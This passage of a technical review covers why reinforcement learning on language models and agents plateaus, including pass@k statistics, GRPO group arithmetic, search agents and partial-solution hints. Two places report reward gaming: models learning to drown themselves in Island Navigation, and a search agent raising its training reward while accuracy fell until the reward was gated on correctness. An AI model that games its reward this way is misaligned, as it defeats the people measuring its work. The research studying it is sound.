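Island Navigation is the best evidence for the exploration account because its observed and hidden scores are the same. The models up to 7B mistook water for the goal and walked into it. Drowning at once loses fewer points than wandering, so GRPO reinforced it, and GiGPO didn't help. The goal was easy to reach. GPT-5-mini averaged 46 points without any training on the task, and one 14B run learned to get about 45. On the fourth task, Distributional Shift, GRPO improved the models at every size, so the training set-up could work.

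### The search agent with a correctness-only reward

Verma reports a plateau in an agent that did have successes to learn from. A 4-billion-parameter model answered questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia and received a reward only for a correct final answer. Its score rose until about step 2,000, then levelled off below the score of Search-R1, a published agent with 3 billion parameters. The smaller agent's higher score makes a capacity limit unlikely. However, Verma trained only a small add-on to the model's weights, and Search-R1 trained on about eight times as much data per step.

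Verma attributes the problem to a reward that depended only on the outcome, not on how the agent searched. An agent that guessed correctly from memory earned as much reward as one that looked the answer up, so training strengthened whichever habit the model already had.

Giving partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one, together with adjustments to GRPO, stopped training from collapsing and raised the plateau somewhat. With partial credit, two wrong answers could earn different rewards, so groups without a fully correct answer provided a signal. Partial credit improves the comparison between rollouts, but it doesn't identify which search within a rollout helped.

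Raising the turn limit to four improved results on questions that need several searches by about 15 percentage points. Under the old limit, the agent ran out of turns before it could finish such questions, so the data contained no successful rollouts for them and finer credit assignment couldn't have helped. The gain resembles what better exploration would produce, but the obstacle was the turn limit rather than the agent's choices. Verma says the model already had the skill, but training continued after the change, so some of the gain may have come from learning.

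A more accurate description of the search tool also raised validation scores in a run that continued training. In a separate test without training, changing only the wording raised scores by about 1 point on average. The new wording must have changed what the model tried in that test, because it can't have improved credit assignment when no updates took place.

Verma then added rewards for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive or repeated searches and for malformed tool calls. The reward function summed these into one number per rollout, so they did not give step-level credit. If an agent made two useful searches and one redundant one, the penalty lowered the advantage of all three. The additions did change which rollouts scored well, and probably encouraged more varied searches.

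The first version of this reward also gave credit for good search habits when the answer was wrong. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Verma then multiplied the extra terms by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and grows with correctness, which stopped the agent from collecting them without answering well.

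The evidence for any lasting gain is mixed. In Verma's main comparison, the agent beat Search-R1 on two of six benchmarks but averaged 28.2 percent against Search-R1's 33.9 percent. Two later evaluations of the best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma does not resolve the conflict. Of all the changes, the effect of changing the turn limit is the easiest to explain, because it made success possible where it had been ruled out. Testing whether poor credit assignment also held the agent back would take a different experiment, such as comparing GRPO with GiGPO using the same questions, prompt, reward and turn limit.

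## Counting rare successes in language models

Finer credit assignment needs at least a few successful rollouts. When a program can check a language model's answers, we can look for these rollouts by sampling many answers and counting the correct ones. If a stalled model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, poor exploration can't explain why it doesn't improve on that problem with training. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it can produce a correct answer, but most training batches will not contain one.

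### When every rollout in the group fails

If all 8 rollouts in a GRPO group fail, every reward equals the group's mean of 0, and each advantage is 0 divided by a standard deviation of 0. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the result is 0 instead of an error. The update multiplies each token's gradient by its rollout's advantage, so the problem contributes nothing. Li and colleagues note that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops groups in which all rollouts fail or all succeed. Dropping these groups avoids wasted computation but doesn't produce a success.

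Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p = 0.001. The chance that a group of 8 contains no success is

(1 − p)⁸ = 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.992.

So 99.2 percent of groups contain no success, and the first success takes about 1/0.008, or 125, groups on average. Half the time it comes within 87 groups, but one time in twenty it takes more than 374.

Training runs seldom return to a problem that often. Cheng and colleagues drew 512 problems at each of 200 steps from a set of 48,000, or about two groups of 16 rollouts per problem. At a fixed success rate of 0.1 percent, the model would have roughly a 3 percent chance of solving a given problem even once in the whole run. Larger groups don't reduce the number of rollouts needed for a success. With 64 rollouts per group, 94 percent of groups contain no correct answer, and the first success takes about 16 groups, which is still about 1,000 rollouts.

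A run can still make slow progress on hard problems overall. If a batch contained 1,024 problems with this success rate, about 8 of the groups would include a correct answer. In a group of 8, a single success gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each, so the update strongly reinforces the success. Updates on other problems can also raise the success rate on a problem whose own groups have not yet included a correct answer.

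An evaluation with many attempts can find successes that training misses. At a success rate of p = 0.001 per attempt, pass@256 is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23 percent, and pass@1024 is about 64 percent.

### What zero successes prove

If n independent attempts all fail, the success rate may still be above zero. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which n failures in a row would have a probability of only 5 percent:

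(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,024 failures, Cheng and colleagues give a bound of 0.29 percent. The last column of this table expresses each bound as training time.

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate could still be | Groups of 8 until the first success at that rate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 3 |
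| 256 | 1.2% | 11 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 43 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 126 |

Sixty-four failures are therefore weak evidence of an exploration problem. At a success rate of 4.6 percent, nearly a third of groups would contain a success, which is plenty for GRPO to learn from. A sensible test uses at least as many attempts per problem as the training run will. It also uses the same prompt, token limit and sampling settings, because the bound applies only to the conditions tested.

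No number of failures proves a capacity limit, because even sampling random tokens would eventually produce a solution. The count can only show that successes are too rare for a given budget. Raising the success rate then requires another method, such as giving the model a hint or a curriculum of easier problems.

### Does RLVR add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can do more than make a model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case that it can't, at least in its current form. They compared trained models, mostly released by other groups and with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Both versions received the same prompt without worked examples. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks as well as programming and visual reasoning, with k up to 1,024 on some problems.

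In all three areas, the trained models' lead at k = 1 disappeared at large k, even for one mathematics model that began nearly 30 percent ahead. This reversal occurred because training left more problems with success rates close to 100 percent, but also more with a rate of zero. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

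Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own most typical ones. That suggests training had selected among solutions the base model could already produce, although this check used only two problems with 16 answers from each model. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Replacing GRPO with any of five other algorithms made little difference, and using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 raised pass@k only slightly.

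A 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. The student was the same size as the base model and could represent the additional solutions, so capacity in the strict sense did not limit the RLVR version of that base model.

One reply is that the runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues report that prolonged reinforcement learning broadened coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. Cheng and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with that work, with large gains mostly on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds. The group arithmetic makes this plausible, because a longer run collects more rare successes. But longer training alone isn't enough. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 fell as training continued, though they leave open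 whether much more training would reverse the result.

### Coverage, problem by problem

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues published a comparison that supports parts of both positions. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics with GRPO and sampled 1,024 answers per problem before and after training. BoxNet, the last task in the table, requires planning how to move boxes to their targets. All figures are percentages.

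| Benchmark and model | pass@1, before → after | pass@1024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Higher pass@1 with lower pass@1024 was the most common pattern, especially in mathematics, but the direction depended on the benchmark, the training data and the model. Some of the changes are too small to interpret. Qwen's loss on AIME 2024 comes from two problems. In 1,024 attempts at each, the base model solved one three times and the other once, while the trained model solved neither. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 1,024 on a problem has a 37 percent chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, so repeating the test could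 easily give a different result. Cheng and colleagues' significance test gives p = 0.5 for each AIME set.

Other changes are too large to be chance. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma went from 0 correct answers to 749 out of 1,024. The upper bound on the success rate after zero successes is 0.29 percent, so training probably raised the rate at least 250-fold. Losses can be just as large. After training on mathematics and programming together, Qwen went from 375 correct programs to none on a problem with up to 100,000 inputs, because every program it wrote ran out of time. A correct base-model program had sorted the numbers first, which makes the calculation fast. On the programming benchmark of 377 problems, this model gained 12 problems and lost 22, although its pass@1 rose from 19.7 to 31.6 percent.

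Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that shifting probability among existing strategies can broaden or narrow coverage. Pass@k is most sensitive to problems with success rates near 1/k. Raising a problem's success rate from 0.01 to 0.1 percent increases its pass@1024 from 10 to 64 percent but adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to its pass@1. A higher pass@1024 therefore does not prove that training produced a new strategy.

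In a direct search for new strategies, a language model sorted answers to 240 questions by solution method. After training, the average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7 percent of answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. But a method could be missing from 16 attempts even if the base model used it 17 percent of the time, so these methods may not have been new to the model, or even rare.

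Much of the dispute is over what should count as a new ability. If the base model would have solved the BoxNet problem once in 10,000 attempts, one can say that training only made the model more reliable. But no ordinary training or evaluation budget would have found that success dependably, so for anyone facing a plateau, training turned a problem that was out of reach into one the model solves routinely.

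### Interaction depth for agents

Another reply is that researchers should look at agents that use tools rather than at single answers. Such an agent can build on what it finds, and repeated independent attempts may not make up for this. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore propose PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds when each may interact with the environment for at most T rounds. They use the usual pass@k estimator and count successes separately for each T. At T = 0 the model must answer without tools, and the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k.

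To give the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up who the director is and then search for that person. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts won't help unless the model already knows or guesses the answer. If the score jumps when the search limit T goes from 1 to 2, the interaction limit was holding the agent back, as the turn limit did in Verma's search agent, and the plateau need not be due to exploration or capacity.

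Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that require searching a small set of paragraphs, and trained a second copy to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. The test used 100 problems of each type, with 64 rollouts per problem and up to five rounds of search. Each entry is the number of problems solved at least once.

| Problem type | Base model | After GRPO | After imitation |
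|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the dependent searches, the base model was slightly better at k = 1, scoring 36.3 percent against the GRPO model's 33.5 percent. The GRPO model overtook it near k = 4 and had its largest lead at k = 64. This is the opposite of the pattern Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

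The evidence for such a strong conclusion is thin. The GRPO model's lead of four problems comes from gaining five over the base model and losing one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22 percent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The comparison with imitation is firmer, because the GRPO model solved nine problems that the imitating model missed, while the imitating model solved only one that the GRPO model missed. But the whole experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and at most 64 attempts per problem. Zero successes in 64 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to 4.6 percent, so the base model might well have solved the five gained problems with more attempts.

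Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a shift of probability towards strategies the base model already had. Both models stopped benefiting from extra rounds at about T = 2, so GRPO had not taught the agent to make longer chains of searches. The trained agent apparently used the same two-step searches to answer a few more problems correctly. This explanation is closer to Yue and colleagues' than the two papers' opposite conclusions suggest.

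### Guesses, temperature and the choice of k

Pass@k counts correct answers, including those reached by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random is right once in 1,000 attempts on average, and its pass@1024 is about 64 percent. The problem is worse on multiple-choice tests. With four options, random guessing gives a pass@16 of 99 percent, so at that k the score depends more on how varied the answers are than on knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, a four-option science test, Cheng and colleagues' base Qwen model scored 91 percent at k = 16 and the model trained on mathematics scored 84 percent, both lower than random guessing.

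A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both its reasoning (the "chain of thought") and its answer are correct. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen, Liu and colleagues, who found that using this measure can change the comparison between base and trained models. It is better in principle, but a person or program has to judge the reasoning, and over hundreds of attempts even occasional errors in judging can cause a failed problem to be counted as solved.

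Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model, leaving out one ambiguous case. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base model's coverage in these small samples. Programming problems provide better evidence, because a program that passes a full set of tests is hardly ever a guess. The same crossover appeared on those problems.

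Sampling settings also affect how often rare successes appear. At temperature τ, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results. If a necessary step has a probability of 1 percent and the only alternative has 99 percent, a temperature of 0.6 cuts the chance of that step to about 0.05 percent. Many evaluations also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, the 99 percent alternative meets the threshold alone, so the necessary step can't occur, however large k is.

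Yue and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0.6 and Cheng and colleagues at 0.7, both with top-p at 0.95. In training, Cheng and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and no top-p limit, so the model may have been able to produce some solutions in training that it could not produce in the test. A test of whether exploration limits training should use the same sampling settings as training. Comparing models at the same temperature can also be misleading, because RLVR usually makes a model's output less varied. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so reduced variety accounts for only part of the difference.

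If k is too small, the comparison can rank the models in the wrong order. On AIME 2024, Cheng and colleagues' trained Qwen model led at k = 256, with 78.9 percent against 75.9, but trailed at k = 1,024. The number of attempts n should also be well above k. When they are equal, a single lucky answer raises the estimate for that problem from 0 to 1. One correct answer in 1,024 attempts gives an estimated pass@1024 of 1 but a pass@256 of only 0.25, which better reflects such weak evidence.

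### Time to first success

Pass@k describes a model at one point in training and doesn't show when a problem came within reach. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, record the first training step t at which at least one attempt at a problem succeeds:

time to first success = min{t : at least one attempt at step t succeeds}.

If no attempt succeeds before training ends, the value is infinite. Averaging over only the solved problems would make a run that solves just the easy ones look fast, so the statistics have to include unsolved problems too. Reporting the share of all problems solved by each step does this.

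A model can suddenly solve a problem after a long wait without having improved. If its success rate on the problem is a constant 0.1 percent, the first correct answer takes about 125 groups on average. At a constant rate of 1 percent, a test of 64 attempts includes a success only 47 percent of the time, so the same problem would switch back and forth between "solved" and "unsolved" across checkpoints.

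Zhu and colleagues' data suggest that much of the movement between solved and unsolved is due to chance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly on the same 1,024 problems, then continued from one checkpoint in two runs that differed only in random sampling. In one run, 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the other, the counts were about 118 and 103. Retesting each newly solved problem with fresh attempts would show whether its success rate had really risen.

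The failed attempts themselves may show which problems are close to a solution. For each token, Zhu and colleagues took the entropy H of the model's prediction and computed exp(H), roughly the number of continuations the model considers plausible. They then compared the start of the answer with the whole:

early uncertainty = average exp(H) over the first 20 percent of tokens / average exp(H) over all tokens.

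If the model chooses among 3 continuations per token on average in the first fifth of an answer and 1.5 over the whole answer, the ratio is 2. Failed attempts had higher ratios on problems the model soon solved than on problems that stayed unsolved. This may be because a model with more options early in an answer sometimes tries a better approach instead of repeating the same failure.

So far the signal is too weak to classify individual problems. In a programming test, the measure ranked a soon-to-be-solved problem above one that stayed unsolved 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That test used plain entropy over the first half of the answer, which had given the clearest separation of the three fractions tried, so the true figure may be lower. The samples are also small. The comparison covered only two continuations, and the three test sets contained 3, 20 and 134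 unsolved problems. The continuation with more early uncertainty solved an average of 12 of the 134 problems, compared with 8.3 for the other.

Zhu and colleagues used the signal to get a gradient from empty groups. Their method gives each failed rollout an advantage between 0 and −1. The rollout with the most early uncertainty gets the largest penalty, on the theory that the model can most easily switch to an alternative where it is uncertain. Compared with GRPO, pass@256 rose from 70 to 80 percent on AIME24 and from 46.7 to 53.3 percent on AIME 2025. Each set has 30 problems, so the gains are three problems and two. With a Llama model, the score rose on AIME24 but fell from 20 to 13.3 percent on AIME 2025. Giving every failure in an empty group the same penalty of −0.1 did worse on all four test sets, so restoring a gradient is not enough if it doesn't reflect which failures were closer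 to a solution.

### Measuring exploration in agents

When an agent never succeeds, counting successes does not show how it searches. Artificial tasks with a known best solution can show this. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces three such tasks, each with a mediocre solution that is easy to find and acts as a trap. The model has a fixed number of queries, and its score is the best value it finds divided by the maximum possible value.

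- HillSearch hides a curve with many moderate peaks and one high, narrow peak. The model picks a point and learns the height there.
- TreeSearch hides rewards along the branches of a tree. Some branches start well but stop improving, while others start badly and end with the highest rewards.
- MaxSatSearch asks for true or false values for a list of variables and reveals how many hidden conditions they satisfy. One heavily weighted condition requires an exact combination of m variables, which a random try hits with probability 1/2ᵐ.

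JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with search programs of a few lines each. On HillSearch, the program spends 80 percent of its queries on points spread over the whole range and the rest near the best point found. With 36 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.85 and the program scored 0.94. On TreeSearch, GPT-5 scored 0.58 and the program for that task scored 0.94. On MaxSatSearch, the scores were 0.68 for GPT-5 and 0.77 for the program. The models tended to keep querying near an early peak or to follow a branch to its end regardless of its rewards.

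Low general ability doesn't fully explain these failures. With 60 queries on TreeSearch, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.95, while GPT-5 scored 0.77. More queries didn't reliably help. A smaller GPT-5 variant in reasoning mode fell from 0.61 to 0.58 on HillSearch when its budget rose from 36 to 48 queries.

Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs improved the scores. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this can't beat an optimal single run on these tasks, so the single runs must have been exploring badly. The same comparison could test a stalled agent using little compute. If several short runs find better solutions than one long run with the same total compute, the agent is probably committing too early.

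Checkpoint coverage, the share of checkpoints an agent finds, is a similar measure for more realistic environments, from *Look Before You Leap* (May 2026). GRPO training on tasks alone reduced average coverage from 28.5 to 18.8 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2 to 12.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The same training raised Qwen3-4B's task success from 23.4 to 73.9 percent, so a rising score can hide a loss of exploration that matters only when the agent meets something unfamiliar.

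Part of the decline came from agents stopping early. In a simulated science laboratory, Qwen2.5-7B explored for 63 steps on average before training and only 7 afterwards. But in the household environment, Qwen3-4B took more steps after training and still found slightly less. Recording both steps and coverage distinguishes an agent that stops early from one that keeps going without finding anything new. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 percent of the checkpoints, so poor exploration isn't inherent to language models.

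GRPO doesn't narrow every kind of behaviour. Zhai and colleagues counted the different sequences of search queries among 64 rollouts per question. They found an average of 40 before GRPO and 46 after it, compared with 15 after imitation of expert solutions. Their agents worked on questions similar to those in training, whereas *Look Before You Leap* measured what agents do without a goal, so an agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

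Coverage can also serve as a reward. Rollouts that all fail at a task usually discover different numbers of checkpoints, so their rewards differ and GRPO can learn from a group that would otherwise give no gradient. *Look Before You Leap* tried this with one exploration rollout for every five task rollouts. Qwen3-4B's average task success was 77.2 percent, compared with 73.9 percent after training on tasks alone. It reached 79.5 percent when the agent could explore before starting the task.

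## Giving a stuck model part of the solution

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, counting successes gives only an upper bound on its success rate. We can learn more by giving the model the start of a correct solution and letting it try to finish. In the maze, this means starting the agent at the locked door with the key in hand. If it opens the door and reaches the chest, the problem is earlier in the route. If it turns round and walks to the coin, finding the key would not have helped.

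Giving a model openings of different lengths from a solution shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose a solution takes five steps. Model A finds the first step in only 0.15 percent of attempts but completes each later step 90 percent of the time. Model B completes each step 25 percent of the time. Both solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so counting successes doesn't distinguish them.

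| Opening supplied | Success of model A | Success of model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Step 1 | 66% | 0.4% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 73% | 1.6% |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 81% | 6% |
| Steps 1 to 4 | 90% | 25% |

Model A lacks one idea, so a short hint is enough to get training started. Model B is unreliable throughout and probably needs training on easier problems, or perhaps a larger network.

Success with help shows only that the model can do the remaining steps. For example, an agent that can open a door when given the key may still never learn to fetch the key. Finding out whether it can learn the whole behaviour requires training it with help and then testing it without.

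### How much of the success is copying

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, measured how giving longer openings of the reference solution affects success on hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The average success rate rose from 0.091 with no help to 0.790 with the full solution.

The upper figure measures copying more than reasoning, because at the full level the prompt contains the entire solution and an instruction to rephrase it. Since the model already has the solution, the missing 21 percent must come from other errors, such as mistakes in rewriting it or extracting the answer. Prompts with 20 to 80 percent of the solution include an instruction to continue without copying, so success on them is better evidence of reasoning, although an 80 percent opening may leave only some arithmetic. Supplying only the final answer would be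 a useful comparison, because a model that does as well with the answer as with the opening may be working backwards from the answer.

Training with openings improved unaided performance, but success remained far below the 79 percent reached with help. Agrawal and colleagues trained on 595 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. The model's unaided success rate on them was 0.7 percent, so this set is harder than the one behind the 0.091 figure. After training with openings, the two best methods succeeded on 6 to 7 percent of unaided attempts, compared with 1.0 percent after plain GRPO. Plain GRPO had little chance to find rare successes, since four passes with 16 rollouts each gave it only 64 attempts per problem.

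### Why encouraging randomness did not help

Qu and colleagues tested whether a stuck model could find the missing step by exploring more, without outside help. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, and problems from three mathematics collections that the model had failed to solve in all 128 attempts.

A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to 2.3 percent. When the team later evaluated the untrained model on the selected problems, it succeeded in 0.57 percent of attempts. At that rate, the model would fail all 128 attempts at a problem 48 percent of the time, and a group of 8 rollouts would contain a success about 4.5 percent of the time. The hard set therefore included problems that the model could solve, but too rarely for efficient training.

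They first tried an entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable tokens, together with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts stayed close to that of plain training. Entropy rose out of control early in training, and the model never recovered. Producing less predictable tokens evidently did not lead the model to new approaches.

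Looser clipping did no better. GRPO normally limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. With an upper limit of 0.2, a token at 1 percent gets no further push once it reaches 1.2 percent. Raising the limit lets the model learn more from a rare success, but it also increased entropy. Qu and colleagues suggest that a single update can't make the whole successful solution likely and mostly boosts tokens such as "Wait" and "maybe". These tokens signal a change of direction and have many plausible continuations, so the model becomes less confident in its old approach without having learned the new one.

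The third remedy was to optimise pass@k directly, so that the model would not spend all its effort on making solved problems more reliable. The version they used gives the rollouts in a group of n these rewards:

reward for a success = k/n,
reward for a failure = (k/n) × (estimated pass@(k − 1) among the other rollouts).

If all the rollouts fail, the second factor is zero and there is no signal. A lone success also provides a weaker signal. In a group of 8 with k = 4, each failure receives 43 percent of the success's reward, and with k = 8 each receives the same reward as the success, so the advantages vanish. In the experiments, larger values of k made both pass@k and average reward worse. The objective can preserve variety on problems that the model sometimes solves, but it can't produce a first success.

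### Training with and without the opening

Qu and colleagues then gave the model part of the solution, using a method called privileged on-policy exploration (POPE). For each hard problem, they take a written solution, try openings of several evenly spaced lengths, and keep the shortest one from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Training then mixes equal numbers of plain problems and problems with an opening. The problems with an opening also include an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from it.

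The model writes its own continuation of the opening, earns the usual reward for a correct answer, and trains only on the tokens it wrote. In the maze, half the rollouts would start with the agent at the door, holding the key. The agent soon learns how to reach the chest from there. In the other rollouts it still has to find the key by chance, but once it does, it is much more likely to reach the chest and earn the reward.

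A language model working unaided rarely reproduces a given opening word for word, so it is less obvious why what it learns with the opening should transfer to attempts without it. Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer to the way reasoning models revisit earlier steps. When given an opening, the model often restates the problem and reworks part of the supplied argument, which gives it practice in situations it might also reach unaided.

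They tested the explanation by telling the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the opening. A model trained with this instruction solved more of the problems than one trained without it when the opening was present, but fewer when the opening was absent. Success with help is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will later do without it.

The next table gives POPE's main results as percentages. "Easy" problems are those the base model solved in about 30 percent of attempts. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 are sets of competition problems on which the model receives no help, and HMMT is usually harder.

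| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 / pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 / pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 / pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
| 256 hard, with openings | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| 256 hard + 256 easy | 8.2 / 23.8 | 57.2 / 82.5 | 37.2 / 62.8 |
| The same, with openings | 14.3 / 38.9 | 58.8 / 83.9 | 38.1 / 67.2 |
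| 256 hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
| The same, with openings | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |

The paper's introduction highlights a rise on AIME 2025 from 48 to 58 percent in pass@1 and from 77 to 83 percent in pass@16, but the openings contributed little to these gains. Training on the same hard and easy problems without openings brought pass@1 to 57.2 percent, so openings account for less than 2 of the nearly 11 points gained. Their effect is clearer on HMMT 2025, where openings raised pass@1 by 3.4 points and pass@16 by 10.3 with 1,000 easy problems in the mixture.

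On the hard problems, plain training raised pass@1 from 0.6 to 13.6 percent, which fits the earlier evidence that the model could already solve many of them, but only rarely. Openings added only 2 points to pass@1 but almost 10 to pass@16, so they mainly enabled the model to solve additional problems.

Training the model to imitate the written solutions worked much worse. After training on full solutions, it scored only 2.0 percent on the hard set, and its AIME 2025 score fell to 33.9 percent. Training it on the openings followed by its own successful continuations gave 5.1 percent on the hard set, and applying reinforcement learning afterward still solved fewer problems than POPE. Imitation did harm even though the same information helped as a starting point, probably because people write solutions in a style quite unlike the model's own reasoning.

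### Ray interference

Adding easy problems without openings cut pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6 to 8.2 percent. Pass@32 on that set also levelled off, whereas it kept rising when the model trained only on hard problems. The network was the same size in both runs, and some attempts at the hard problems succeeded, so neither network size nor a complete lack of successes explains this plateau.

Qu and colleagues attribute it to an effect that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) described in *Ray Interference*. The effect arises when improving one skill disturbs another, because both depend on shared weights, and the agent also learns more slowly about skills it performs badly. Good skills then improve quickly and make weak ones worse. Once the good skills are nearly perfect, the agent starts to improve the weak ones, but from such a low level that the total score hardly moves.

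The simplest example has two situations and two actions, with a different correct action in each situation. The policy shares one weight between them, a general preference for one action over the other. Let J₁ and J₂ be the chances of choosing correctly in each situation, and write a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). With very small updates, the chances change at the rates

change in J₁ = 2a² − ab,
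change in J₂ = 2b² − ab.

The term ab is the interference. Suppose training begins with J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.5. Then a = 0.09 and b = 0.25, so J₂ rises at a rate of 0.103 while J₁ falls at a rate of 0.006. By the time J₂ reaches 0.9, J₁ has only returned to about 0.1, and the total score is rising at a sixth of its original speed. If J₁ were 0.01 and J₂ were 0.99, the total would rise more than 80 times slower than that. Throughout, a policy that chooses correctly in both situations exists, and the agent sometimes succeeds in both.

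Supervised learning has no such plateau in this example, even with the same shared weight. The learner sees the correct action every time, so the size of its update is proportional to 1 − J, which is large when performance is poor. In reinforcement learning the factor is J(1 − J), because the agent has to choose the correct action before it can learn from it. At a success rate of 1 percent, the factor is 0.99 for supervised learning and 0.0099 for reinforcement learning. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces this imbalance but can't help a group with no successes.

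Qu and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model by training it on one easy problem and one hard one. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, the reward stayed at zero until a chance success, after which it learned quickly. Adding an easy problem on an unrelated subject made learning the hard one much slower. A related easy problem interfered less. It slightly sped up learning according to the paper's text, but slowed it down according to a figure caption. The model learned fastest when the added problem was a version of the hard one that included the opening of a solution.

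The comparison between related and unrelated problems is the best evidence for interference. Any second problem takes rollouts away from the hard one, which could slow learning even without conflict in the weights. But both easy problems took the same share of rollouts and had similar success rates at the start, so the difference in their effects must come from their content. The larger mixtures are less conclusive because the hard problems' share of rollouts changes. If training draws problems evenly, adding 1,000 easy problems leaves the hard ones with about a fifth of the rollouts. Adding openings raises that share to about a third, which may explain part of the recovery.

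Schaul and colleagues recommend detecting ray interference by plotting each skill separately and checking whether some stall while others improve. Averaging many runs can hide this pattern because the plateaus come at different times. If a stalled skill improves when each skill is given its own network and trained on the same fixed data, the shared network was the obstacle. A larger shared network may also end the plateau by reducing conflict between skills, which is another reason not to infer a capacity limit just because a larger network does better.

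One common curriculum design makes the problem worse by giving more practice to whichever tasks have recently improved most. Under ray interference, those tasks are already suppressing learning on the others.

### Hints, strategy names and curricula

Giving a model the start of a solution requires an existing solution, which a problem of real interest may not have. Other methods help in different ways, and what their success shows about the base model depends on how much they reveal.

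| Help | Outside information needed | What success suggests about the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of a solution (Qu and colleagues) | A correct solution to each hard problem | It can finish from a point that it rarely reaches |
| Hint written by the model itself (Liao, Dong and colleagues) | A correct solution, which the model condenses | It can carry out a plan that it rarely finds |
| Name of a technique (Lee, Park and colleagues) | Suggestions from another model, which need not solve the problem | It knows the technique but rarely chooses it |
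| Worked examples and a curriculum (Cai and colleagues) | A teacher's solutions to 20 problems per round | It can learn the behaviour, though it may not have known it before |

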